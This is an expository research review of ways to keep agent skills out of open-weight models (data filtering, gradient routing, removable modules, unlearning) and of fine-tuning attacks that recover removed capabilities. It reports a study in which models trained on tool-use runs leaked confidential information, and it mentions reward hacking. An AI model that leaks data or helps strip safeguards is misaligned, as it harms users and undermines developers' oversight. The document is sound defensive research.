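Filtering whole documents discards unrelated text and still misses some of the text it targets. The document classifier marked 18 per cent of the pages as medical, but only about half the tokens in those pages were medical. Only 23 per cent of all pages contained no medical tokens, so many pages that passed the filter still had some. Language models can learn from these small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. To remove a paragraph about medication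 from a travel guide, a document filter has to discard the whole guide, while a token filter can cut just the paragraph.

Labelling individual tokens by hand would take far too long, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They had other language models describe the features and pick out 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these far more strongly than usual, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them at all. This way, the label covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Running this on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of each token.

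The experiments used the labels in two ways. With masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model cannot read them either. Across many filter settings, token filtering impaired prediction of medical text as much as document filtering did, while impairing prediction of biology text less. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

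Removing the data also made it easier to train the models to refuse. After training to refuse medical questions, the filtered models refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary requests. This suggests that a developer who filters out agent data could also train the released model to decline tool use, although fine-tuning could undo that training.

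### What a compute slowdown measures

The best-known result in Rathi and Radford is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text, for the 1.8-billion-weight model with token removal. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. To calculate the slowdown, Rathi and Radford train unfiltered models with increasing amounts of compute and measure how well each predicts medical text. They then find the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model predicts medical text as well as a filtered model trained with compute C_f. The slowdown is C_f/C_b, so a value of 7,000 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

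A little algebra shows why the effect grows with scale. Suppose the prediction loss falls as a power of compute, with L_b = a · C^(−α) for unfiltered models and L_f = b · C^(−β) for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal gives

C_f / C_b = (b/a)^(1/α) · C_f^(1 − β/α).

Filtering makes medical loss fall more slowly, so β is smaller than α and the slowdown increases with C_f. Rathi and Radford saw this throughout the range they tested. They warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn from the few examples the filter misses.

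The exact figure of 7,000 is somewhat uncertain because it seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' trend beyond the data. The compute needed to train a model efficiently grows roughly with the square of its size, so one seven-thousandth of the compute would correspond to a model of about 22 million weights, which is smaller than any in the series.

The figure of 7,000 also doesn't directly measure the cost of an attack, because it describes the model before anyone has tried to retrain it. In a separate experiment, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The largest model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one protected by RMU, an unlearning method. Masking needed three times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times. Thirteen is an improvement but far below 7,000, and neither number is the cost multiplier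 defined earlier. An unfiltered model already knows the medicine, but an unfiltered chat model still needs agentic training, so the effect of filtering agent data has to be measured against the cost of that training.

Filtering also works better when it starts early. In models of up to 521 million weights, starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Developers mostly add large collections of agent runs in mid-training and can easily leave them out. But ordinary pretraining text also contains terminal sessions and tool documentation, so a developer who filtered only the mid-training data might lose much of the benefit.

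### Designing a filter for agency

A search found no published attempt to limit a model's agent skills by filtering agent data out of its training corpus. The closest match, *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026), describes a filter with the opposite purpose. It keeps runs in which the language model chooses the tool calls and drops those in which an ordinary program chooses them and uses the model only to classify, score or describe things. According to the paper, training on the dropped runs produces a good classifier and narrator but not a competent agent, because those runs contain no agent decisions to imitate. A safety filter could do the reverse, dropping the runs in which the model chooses the tool calls and keeping those in which the program does.

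Complete agent trajectories should be the easiest material to find. Developers who build agent datasets already check their structure. *ZGCM-1* (2026), for example, describes checks that every tool call has valid arguments, a unique identifier and a matching result. A developer could use similar checks to find and remove trajectories. Each run in the corpus for *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) also begins with the scaffold's instructions and tool definitions, which are distinctive. But the corpus covers more than ten scaffolds, so a filter written for one format would miss most of it.

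*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how an environment responds, so the agent's actions appear in the user's turns and the results in the assistant's, the reverse of the usual arrangement. A classifier would do better to learn the general pattern of action, result and next action than the labels in any particular format. Removing whole runs would also deprive the model of the code reading and error diagnosis in them.

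Isolated tool-call records are harder to separate from useful data. They usually consist of a function name and arguments in a structured format such as JSON, perhaps with an identifier and a result. Web services exchange similar messages, and programmers want a model that can write them. A classifier could look for a list of available tools followed by a model's choice among them, but a record without this context may be indistinguishable from an ordinary service log.

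Code execution traces show a program together with its output, error messages or the changing values of its variables. A filter can recognize them by interpreter prompts and the layout of error reports. But they are also common in programming tutorials, notebooks and question-and-answer sites, where they help a model learn what code does. A filter could keep programs shown with a single result and remove sequences in which someone runs a program, reads the error, edits the code and runs it again. That would target the loop that matters for agency, but it would also remove many good debugging examples.

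Terminal logs contain the same loop, alternating shell prompts, commands and output. People posted most of the older ones in support forums, installation guides and bug reports. A classifier may not be able to tell a person's session from an agent's, but the difference hardly matters here because both show how to act on a result. A model trained without these logs would probably give worse advice on installing and repairing software.

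Tool documentation is the weakest candidate for removal. A classifier could catch many of the descriptions written for agents, because they tend to follow a fixed schema and explain when to use each tool. But they overlap heavily with ordinary software documentation, and removing that would badly damage a model's ability to write code. Removal would also have little benefit, because a scaffold can put the documentation back in the prompt.

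All five kinds of material mix agentic and ordinary content, so token-level filtering should help. A developer could keep the source code and error messages in a run and remove the tokens in which the agent chooses its next action. Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole documents or sentences was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels, so a developer could start by labelling whole documents as agent runs or not. But in their tests, even a small increase in wrong labels made filtering much less effective, though larger models could partly make up for a filter that removed too much.

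The boundary is also becoming harder to draw because agent output is entering public code and web text. People publish agent runs as datasets, paste sessions into bug reports and blog posts, and save instruction files for coding agents alongside their software. Some coding tools add the agent's name to each commit message, which makes the agent's code easy to find. But the finished code usually contains none of the steps that produced it, so a filter that looks for action loops would let it through. Such code probably teaches a model much more about coding than about acting as an agent. A developer could avoid most of this material by using only text from before coding agents became common, but the training data would then not cover newer software.

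### Whether acting is more like knowledge or habit

Filtering works better for some things than others. Models trained on text filtered for toxicity or harmful instructions are not consistently harder to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not on tendencies that a model can show without such knowledge. Casper and colleagues find a similar pattern across other studies, and leave open whether filtering can limit capabilities closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive hacking.

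Agency seems to involve both precise knowledge and habits. The format of a tool call is precise knowledge, but it takes only a few lines to explain. Persisting with a task, checking results and changing plans are closer to habits, and they appear in almost any account of people getting things done. If filtering training data removes precise knowledge more effectively than habits, it would work best on tool-call formats, which are also the easiest part of agency to put back.

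The best counterargument is that ordinary text rarely records the whole process, because people publish the repair that worked and leave out the failed attempts. *Let It Flow* (2025) distinguishes agent data from ordinary code by its length, its dependence on earlier steps and its examples of recovering from partial failure, including undoing changes and revising plans. If these skills depend on long, complete records that are rare outside agent datasets, a filter could remove most of what a model needs to learn them. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a model without tool-use data lagged well behind another base model after the same initial agentic training.

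The same project also shows a way around the filter. Its developers converted ordinary text describing multi-step procedures into tool-use trajectories. Repair manuals and laboratory protocols therefore contain some of the raw material for agent training, but no sensible filter would remove them. An attacker can convert such text into trajectories after the model is released.

### What visible content can miss

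Removing the obvious parts of a run may also leave some of its influence behind. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 1,000 artificial tool-use runs, some of which included harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's process. In a test scenario where the model could leak confidential information, it did so 24.9 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent before fine-tuning. After another language model removed the harmful steps and references to their results, training on the cleaned runs produced almost the same leak rate, 24.6 per cent. Training on runs that were harmless from the start produced a rate of 15.5 per cent.

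Dixit concludes that the tendency was spread throughout the runs and not just in the harmful steps. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. The data-cleaning instructions were to leave each run's opening message unchanged, and that message listed all the available tools, including the resource-monitoring tools that featured in the harmful runs. Some visible traces therefore probably survived the cleaning. The study also used only one model, only supervised fine-tuning, and a single prompt for each main test.

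The study measured a disposition to misbehave, not skill at completing tasks, so it cannot show that a model would learn agency from runs with the actions removed. But it is a reason to be careful with token-level filtering of agent runs. Removing the medical words from a medical article takes out most of what the developer wants to block, but the order of the results left in an agent run may still reveal what the agent did. Dropping the whole run is safer, but it loses the useful text that token filtering was supposed to preserve.

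### How much an attacker would have to put back

The biology filter works better because the material it blocks is scarce. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. At the 1.5 cents each quoted earlier, the same money would buy more than 13 million synthetic tool-use conversations. Attackers may not need to make their own, since collections such as *TOUCAN* (2025), with 1.5 million tool-use runs on real tool servers, already exist. If filtering works mainly against people who are short of data, it is poorly suited to stopping them from training a model into an agent.

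A rough calculation suggests the extra cost might be small. The corpus for *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* contains about 39 billion tokens, around 128 times as many as the longest attack on the biology filter. Training a nine-billion-weight model on all of it would take about 1,460 GPU-hours, or $3,700. This estimate uses the same assumptions as the earlier ones and ignores the extra compute needed for long inputs. Adding those GPU-hours to the *Glasseek* budget of 1,776 gives a cost multiplier of about 1.8.

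That figure assumes that the attacker has a comparable corpus and that training on it makes up for everything the filter removed. The multiplier would be higher if later training can't easily replace what a model learns from early exposure to terminal sessions and debugging, and lower if a fraction of the corpus is enough.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could give the public a filtered model and give trusted users a full one, made by training the filtered model on the missing material. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer and still quite expensive for an attacker. For agents, that difference in expense would have to come from data or training environments that the developer keeps private. An attacker who could get equally good ones elsewhere would spend roughly what the developer spent.

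## The case for confining agent skills to a removable part

A developer that filters out agent data has to do more training to build an agent for its own use. A third approach is to train one model on everything, steer what it learns from agent data into a marked part of the network, and delete that part from the public copy only. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on a subject may work less well than including the subject in pretraining. If that applies to agent skills, the private copy gets the more effective training, while an attacker can only fine-tune the public one.

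Researchers have tried this mostly on languages, story topics and weapons-related science, so for agent skills it is still a proposal.

### Masking the gradient

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict this by putting a mask on the backward pass, the stage at which the gradient travels back through the network from the prediction error. For each example, the mask assigns a number α to each connection, and training multiplies the gradient on that connection by α. If D(v) is the masked gradient at a unit v, then

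D(v) = Σ α(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where the sum covers every unit u that v feeds into. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and an α of 0 blocks the connection. The forward pass, in which the model reads the text and makes its prediction, stays the same. The whole network therefore helps to predict an agent trajectory, but only the part that the mask leaves open learns from it.

To remove a skill, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate.

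1. They add new, randomly initialised neurons to some of the layers.
2. They train the whole model from scratch. Ordinary text updates all the weights as usual. For chosen tokens in the blocked text, they lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. They delete the new neurons and fine-tune the model very briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

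After the third step, the public file no longer contains those weights, so an attacker can't unlock them. But the attacker can still add new neurons or a LoRA adapter and train those on agent data, because deleting the weights doesn't remove the model's capacity to relearn what they held.

### Why incomplete labels can be enough

The argument for routing agent data to a removable part of the model, rather than filtering it out, is that labels always miss some of it. Whatever a filter misses trains the whole model. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing limits this damage through an effect they call absorption. The labelled examples create useful features in the removable part. Those features also help to predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In one test, they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of a model's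 activations, but the tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also ended up closely aligned with that dimension.

Cloud and colleagues ran their main unlearning experiment on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The blocked stories were the fifth of the data that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, routing followed by deletion removed more than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 blocked stories. When every blocked story was labelled, filtering resisted retraining best. After the researchers corrected for the general damage that deletion caused, routing was only about as robust in this case as RMU, the unlearning method mentioned earlier. The damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

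They also trained a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing just 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction loss by 1.69 on biology papers, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair on web text and 20 steps of relearning on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. The biology figure barely changed when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens. However, this was a very weak attack because the relearning used only two examples.

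### Keeping the skill out of the rest of the network

Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, a stricter version of the method from Cloud and colleagues, who mask the gradient of a neuron's output. That masking also disturbs learning in earlier layers, and it still lets blocked text change the weights that carry the output forward. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally, then set those of the protected weights to zero before the update. They reserve some attention heads and neurons in every layer for the blocked subject and sort the training data into three groups.

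| Training text | Forward pass | Updates the marked part | Updates the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as blocked | Whole network | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as safe | Marked part switched off | No | Yes |

Switching off the marked part on safe text teaches the rest of the network to manage without it, so deletion does less harm.

They measured leakage on a bilingual model by treating Spanish as the blocked subject and leaving some of the Spanish text unlabelled. After the marked part was deleted, a model trained with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000, or 0.7 per cent as many. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This may be because unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the marked part, as the gradients indicated.

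For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then fine-tuned it on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, or 92 million biology tokens. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 50 steps. Two models trained on filtered data needed 325 and 350, so masking resisted retraining about as well as filtering.

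Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, so the attacker needed two-thirds as much biology text as the original training contained. A removable part that worked this well for agent skills would have roughly the same cost multiplier as a filter, about 1.8 on the earlier estimate, unless the filter had missed a lot of agent data.

Some of the resistance may also come from the masked model being slightly less capable overall. Masking slowed general learning by 5 or 6 per cent (the paper gives both figures). When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a filtered model trained for less time, so that both had equal general ability, the two relearning curves converged in the later stages.

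### Modules that the developer withholds

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each restricted subject has its own small module alongside the main network in every layer. Training text on that subject always updates its module but only sometimes updates the main network. Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-weight model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can use any combination of these modules, so one training run replaces a separate filtered run for each version of the model. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the restricted modules before an open-weight release.

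Roland and colleagues score removal by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the removed subject equally well, so a lower score means better removal. With labels on only half the data, their model scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. A model that scores 0.60 still has a good deal of ability in the subject, although they suspect that much of what small models know about any subject is general language structure. Removal improved as models grew from 50 million to five billion weights, closely following the results for filtering. Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, while the 800-million-weight model was trained on roughly 40 million per subject, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the skill.

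When the labels were complete, a simpler method worked as well as routing. Roland and colleagues trained a model without the restricted subjects, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each subject. A developer whose agent data consists of clearly marked trajectories could do the same and never publish the adapter. Routing is more useful for terminal logs and debugging sessions, which are hard to label, but it may handle inconsistent labels less well than missing ones. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a related method that isolates memorised text in removable neurons, and the isolation weakened when half the identifiers for repeated passages were inconsistent.

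Post-training is a bigger uncertainty for agents, because much of their skill comes from it. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation.

### Moving a skill after training

All these methods require pretraining from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method meant to move knowledge within finished models. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts used most for blocked text relative to ordinary text, and weakens the originals. Further training uses gradient masks and adjusts the router so that blocked text goes to the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to what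 remains. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions answered correctly, where guessing gives 25%.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Copies deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Copies reattached after RMU, fine-tuned, deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

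Deletion alone left most of the knowledge in place, and RMU suppressed much of what remained. The headline figure for Qwen3.5, 42.8 in the last row, is for a model that the developer fine-tunes with the copies attached. The copies can absorb any biology the training brings back, and the developer deletes them before release. Someone who downloads the public model has no copies to attach, so the row above is a better guide to what later fine-tuning can do. In that row, 250 million tokens of general instruction data, with the life-science material taken out, undid between half and two-thirds of the removal. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, did not regain their blocked knowledge from training on Wikipedia.

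REX was still better than RMU alone, under which the scores recovered to between 71.5 and 81.0 after the same fine-tuning. The recovery was smaller on cybersecurity questions, where all three models ended at about 36 per cent, compared with 51 to 59 per cent originally. For a developer that already has a trained agent, REX would be much cheaper than starting again, but its results suggest that a skill is harder to isolate after training than to confine from the start.

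### Unlearning, then copying into fresh weights

A developer can also suppress the skill in a finished model and then train a new model to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the imitating model's starting weights matter. They trained one 100-million-weight model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost matched those of the English-only model in both languages, but it still relearned Korean quickly. A randomly initialised model trained to imitate the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

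This is probably because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. Fine-tuning finds a set close to the old weights, where the machinery for Korean is still present but unused. A newly initialized network has no such machinery, and it doesn't need any to imitate a model that predicts Korean badly.

Starting afresh is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights partially. Their method, UNDO, begins distillation from

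θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to discard (this α has nothing to do with the mask). At α = 0, the student starts with the unlearned weights. With α and β both 1, it starts from scratch. A larger α makes the skill harder to relearn but generally requires more distillation to repair the model. In small language and arithmetic models, the strongest setting was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

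The result was weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a real two-billion-weight model. UNDO made weapons-related knowledge harder to relearn, but it also lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88 per cent, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a short distillation run, which used text amounting to 0.015 per cent of the original corpus. That explanation is plausible, and a large developer could check it. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones for release, so unlearning agent skills first would add little to their costs.

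### What a test on agent skills would look like

The existing experiment closest to agent behaviour is a small one by Cloud and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train an agent in a five-by-five grid with two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts. When the target the agent reached was labelled, the training process updated only the expert network for that target. Using the diamond expert alone then steered the agent towards diamonds, even when only a small share of the targets had been labelled. This separated the two destinations, but the diamond expert could still navigate the grid, and a safeguard against agentic training would have to remove that ability.

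Reinforcement learning may also make gradient routing less reliable. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. The method sometimes failed to remove the hacking, and in toy environments the gradients did not separate as clearly as they had in Shilov and colleagues' work.

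A small demonstration on planning could use a text world of rooms, keys and locked doors. The safe data would describe the world and answer single questions, such as which key opens the blue door. The blocked data would be complete runs in which an agent uses tool calls to find the key and reach the door, with only half the runs labelled. After deletion, the model should still answer the single questions but fail at the full task in a scaffold. Testers should also give it tools with unfamiliar names and explain their format in the prompt. If the model then succeeds, deletion has removed a format but not the ability to plan. Finally, they should retrain the model by imitation and reinforcement learning, and compare how much training it needs with how much a filtered model and an ordinary chat model need.

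The network outside the removable part could easily learn to plan anyway. Selective gradient masking switches the removable part off during training on safe text, so the rest of the network has to learn whatever planning is needed to predict code, manuals and worked solutions. On an agent trajectory, the whole network makes the prediction, and the removable part learns only from the remaining error. If the rest of the network already predicts most of the trajectory, that error is mostly about tool names and formats. Absorption then works against the developer, because the useful features already exist outside the removable part.

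Routing debugging sessions and manuals to the removable part as well would take away some of the public model's coding ability, just as filtering them out would. REX had a similar side effect. On the biosecurity task, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the fall in a general-knowledge test score, though they made up only 15 per cent of the questions. Unlearning the leftover planning and distilling the result into fresh weights would run into the same overlap between planning and coding, since a student model that learns to imitate good predictions of ordinary debugging text may learn to plan from them.

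## The case that no safeguard in released weights lasts

Tamper-resistant training, data filtering and removable parts each have their own weaknesses, but sceptics also argue that no safeguard inside the weights lasts, because the attacker can keep changing the model after the developer has released it. Zloczower and colleagues argue that simulating a longer attack does not solve this problem, because the attacker can respond by training for even longer. Each of the four loss templates gives only limited protection, covering, for example, the area around the released weights or the course of one short simulated attack. Enough fine-tuning steps will move the weights outside the area where the developer trained the model to resist, and nothing after release keeps them within it.

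In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider three ways a developer could set a model's weights to slow later gradient training. One is to leave the model in a bad local minimum, where the loss is high but every small change makes it higher. Such minima are rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and adding noise to the training can move the model out of them. Another is to start far from any weights that do the blocked task well. But a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have not worked. Rosati and colleagues pursue the third, which is to make the loss surface so steep that only tiny training steps are stable. But they also prove that an attacker can undo a broad class of such methods by enlarging the model.

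Everyone, including the people who built TAR and the biology filter, accepts the sceptics' basic point that enough training will teach a model almost anything. They disagree about how much training is enough. The sceptics' best evidence comes from tests in which researchers attacked safeguards that had looked strong.

### What a short test can miss

Suppose that each step of fine-tuning closes 1 per cent of the distance between the current weights and weights that do the blocked task perfectly, and that the loss is the square of that distance. After n steps, the loss has fallen to

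0.99^(2n)

of its starting value. After 64 steps, the length of TAR's simulated attacks, 28 per cent of the loss is left. After 1,000 steps, about two billionths of it is left. A developer who stops at 64 steps sees an attack that still has a long way to go, and could easily mistake that for resistance.

If a safeguard limits each training step to removing 0.2 per cent of the remaining loss, 88 per cent of the loss is left after 64 steps, 14 per cent after 1,000, and two billionths after 10,000. Without the safeguard, the loss falls to two billionths after 1,000 steps. The safeguard therefore makes the attacker take ten times as many steps, but a 64-step test makes the model look almost immune.

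Real attacks do not follow this curve exactly. TAR's plateau of about 500 steps is closer to a fixed delay than to a constant slowdown, and the difference matters a great deal for agentic training. A tenfold slowdown makes a run ten times as long, whatever its original length. If a safeguard instead adds D steps to a run that would otherwise take N, the multiplier for that run is

1 + D/N,

which shrinks towards 1 as the run gets longer.

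The 32,000 examples in TAR's plateau, at 256 tokens each, come to about 8 million tokens. The corpus of agent runs in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* has about 39 billion, so a plateau of the same length would add roughly 0.02 per cent to a training run over the whole corpus. Simulating longer attacks on agent data would probably lengthen the plateau, but it would have to be nearly 5,000 times as long to double the length of that run.

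### Unlearned knowledge that came back

Unlearning was the first of these methods to fail repeated outside tests. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO (which trains a model away from unwanted answers), with ordinary refusal training on the same seven-billion-weight model. Each of the three treatments cut the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4 per cent to just under 30 per cent.

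Łucki and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on ten examples that contained none of the blocked knowledge. Accuracy rose to 61.6 per cent for RMU, 57.0 for refusal training and 52.7 for NPO, while general knowledge scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely. The examples could not have taught the models the answers, so the answers must already have been in the weights. Changing the RMU model's activations as it ran, without any training, brought its accuracy to 64.7 per cent.

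Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does. NPO held up best against most of the attacks, and the researchers see signs that it removes knowledge more thoroughly. It also lowered the model's general-knowledge score by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

If an attacker fine-tunes on the blocked facts themselves, it is hard to tell whether the training uncovered hidden knowledge or taught it afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, got round this by using facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of historical events. They made a model unlearn all of them, fine-tuned it on four-fifths, and tested it on the rest. Their definition of removal is strict. If θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct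 answer to a question, then the procedure removes the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different.

None of the three methods Deeb and Roger tested came close. They divide the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts by the original model's accuracy, after giving both models the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovery rate was at least 88 per cent. The ratio slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing among four options already scores 25 per cent. If the original model scored 65 per cent, for instance, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 57 per cent, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original model's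 score. Even when RMU was applied strongly enough to ruin the model's general ability, fine-tuning still brought back most of the hidden facts.

The one exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods removed these fairly well, with recovery rates below 35 per cent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and warn that tests on freshly taught facts make unlearning look better than it is. The result might be encouraging for agent skills, since developers add much of the skill late, in mid-training and post-training. But birthdays are isolated facts, and the same test couldn't show whether a skill is gone because, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, practice on some coding problems helps with others whether or not the model could code before.

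*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) covers a wider range of defence methods. According to Łucki and colleagues, an early version of the study found eight of them vulnerable, to varying degrees, to attacks not tailored to the defence. The fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models took only one to 50 steps.

### How many steps recovery takes

Rosati and colleagues compared recovery speed directly by counting the training steps each model under attack took to score above 60 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. They attacked nine safeguarded versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model without a safeguard, and the more strictly filtered of O'Brien and colleagues' models, each at five learning rates. The table gives average step counts for three of the rates and seven of the eleven models, plus NPO.

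| Model | Accuracy before attack (%) | Steps, lowest rate | Steps, second-highest rate | Steps, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48.2 | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20.4 | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 25.9 | over 510 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | over 510 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO (unlearning) | 28.2 | over 510 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0 | over 510 | 66 | 66 |
| GradDiff (unlearning) | 22.7 | over 510 | 70 | 50 |
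| Filtered training data | 40.8 | – | over 510 | 126 |

At the second-highest rate, all nine safeguarded Llama models recovered in 23 to 70 steps. The filtered model had reached only 47.6 per cent after 510 steps, even though it started closer to the target than any of the nine. This fits the idea that a model relearns hidden knowledge much faster than it learns something new.

However, the gap is hard to interpret because the filtered model has a different base. O'Brien and colleagues trained it from scratch on far less text than a commercial model gets. Rosati and colleagues also note that its unfiltered version learns effectively only from about the second-highest rate upwards, so the filter may not explain all of the delay at that rate. At the highest rate, the filtered model recovered in 126 steps. The table has no row for the unfiltered version, so readers cannot separate the filter's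 effect from the base model's.

A developer who tested TAR only at the lowest rate could mistake a weak safeguard for a strong one, because accuracy is still at 30.7 per cent after 510 steps. An attacker would try the other rates. If each model faces the rate that works best against it, the nine safeguarded models need between two and seven times as many steps as the undefended one. That range is rough, because Rosati and colleagues seem to have checked the scores every ten steps, and the undefended model passed the target at the first check.

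### When others repeat the test

*Representation Noising* (2024), by lead author Domenic Rosati, Jan Wehner and colleagues, introduced RepNoise and reported that it was the only defence in its comparison to resist every attack consistently. Deeb and Roger later attacked a RepNoise model supplied by the method's developers. After a wide search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Rosati is also the lead author of the 2026 comparison, which gave one of the harsher results for RepNoise, with the defence lasting about 30 steps.

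The best-known re-test is Qi, Wei and colleagues' *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which examined RepNoise and TAR. As Zloczower and colleagues summarise it, the study repeated the attacks with different random seeds, or changed the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the format of the prompts or the data. These changes overturned conclusions from the original evaluations, even though they are ordinary differences between fine-tuning runs and don't target a weak point in the defence.

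In response, Tamirisa and colleagues corrected their random seeds and cleaned their retained data. Qi and colleagues could then no longer extract the blocked knowledge from the retrained models by prompting alone. Outside testing can therefore improve safeguards, but only for models that the developer has not released yet.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how much a defence's test results can depend on the random seed. The paper presents a defence called BECON, which RepNoise at first seemed to beat in two of the attack settings. The researchers then ran both defences with three seeds. In one setting, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2 (lower is better), while BECON's stayed between 32.9 and 34.3, so RepNoise won only on the first seed. A team that tested its own defence only once and scored 9.6 could report an impressive result in good faith.

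In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found the same kind of inconsistency in TAR. TAR made tampering harder overall, but the same attack succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others.

An unreliable safeguard protects less than its average result implies, because the attacker needs only one successful run. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the attacker needs 1/q attempts on average. A safeguard that defeats four attempts out of five therefore raises that average to five, and an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker who watches the loss can also abandon bad runs early, so five attempts can take less compute than five full runs.

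### The same attack, continued

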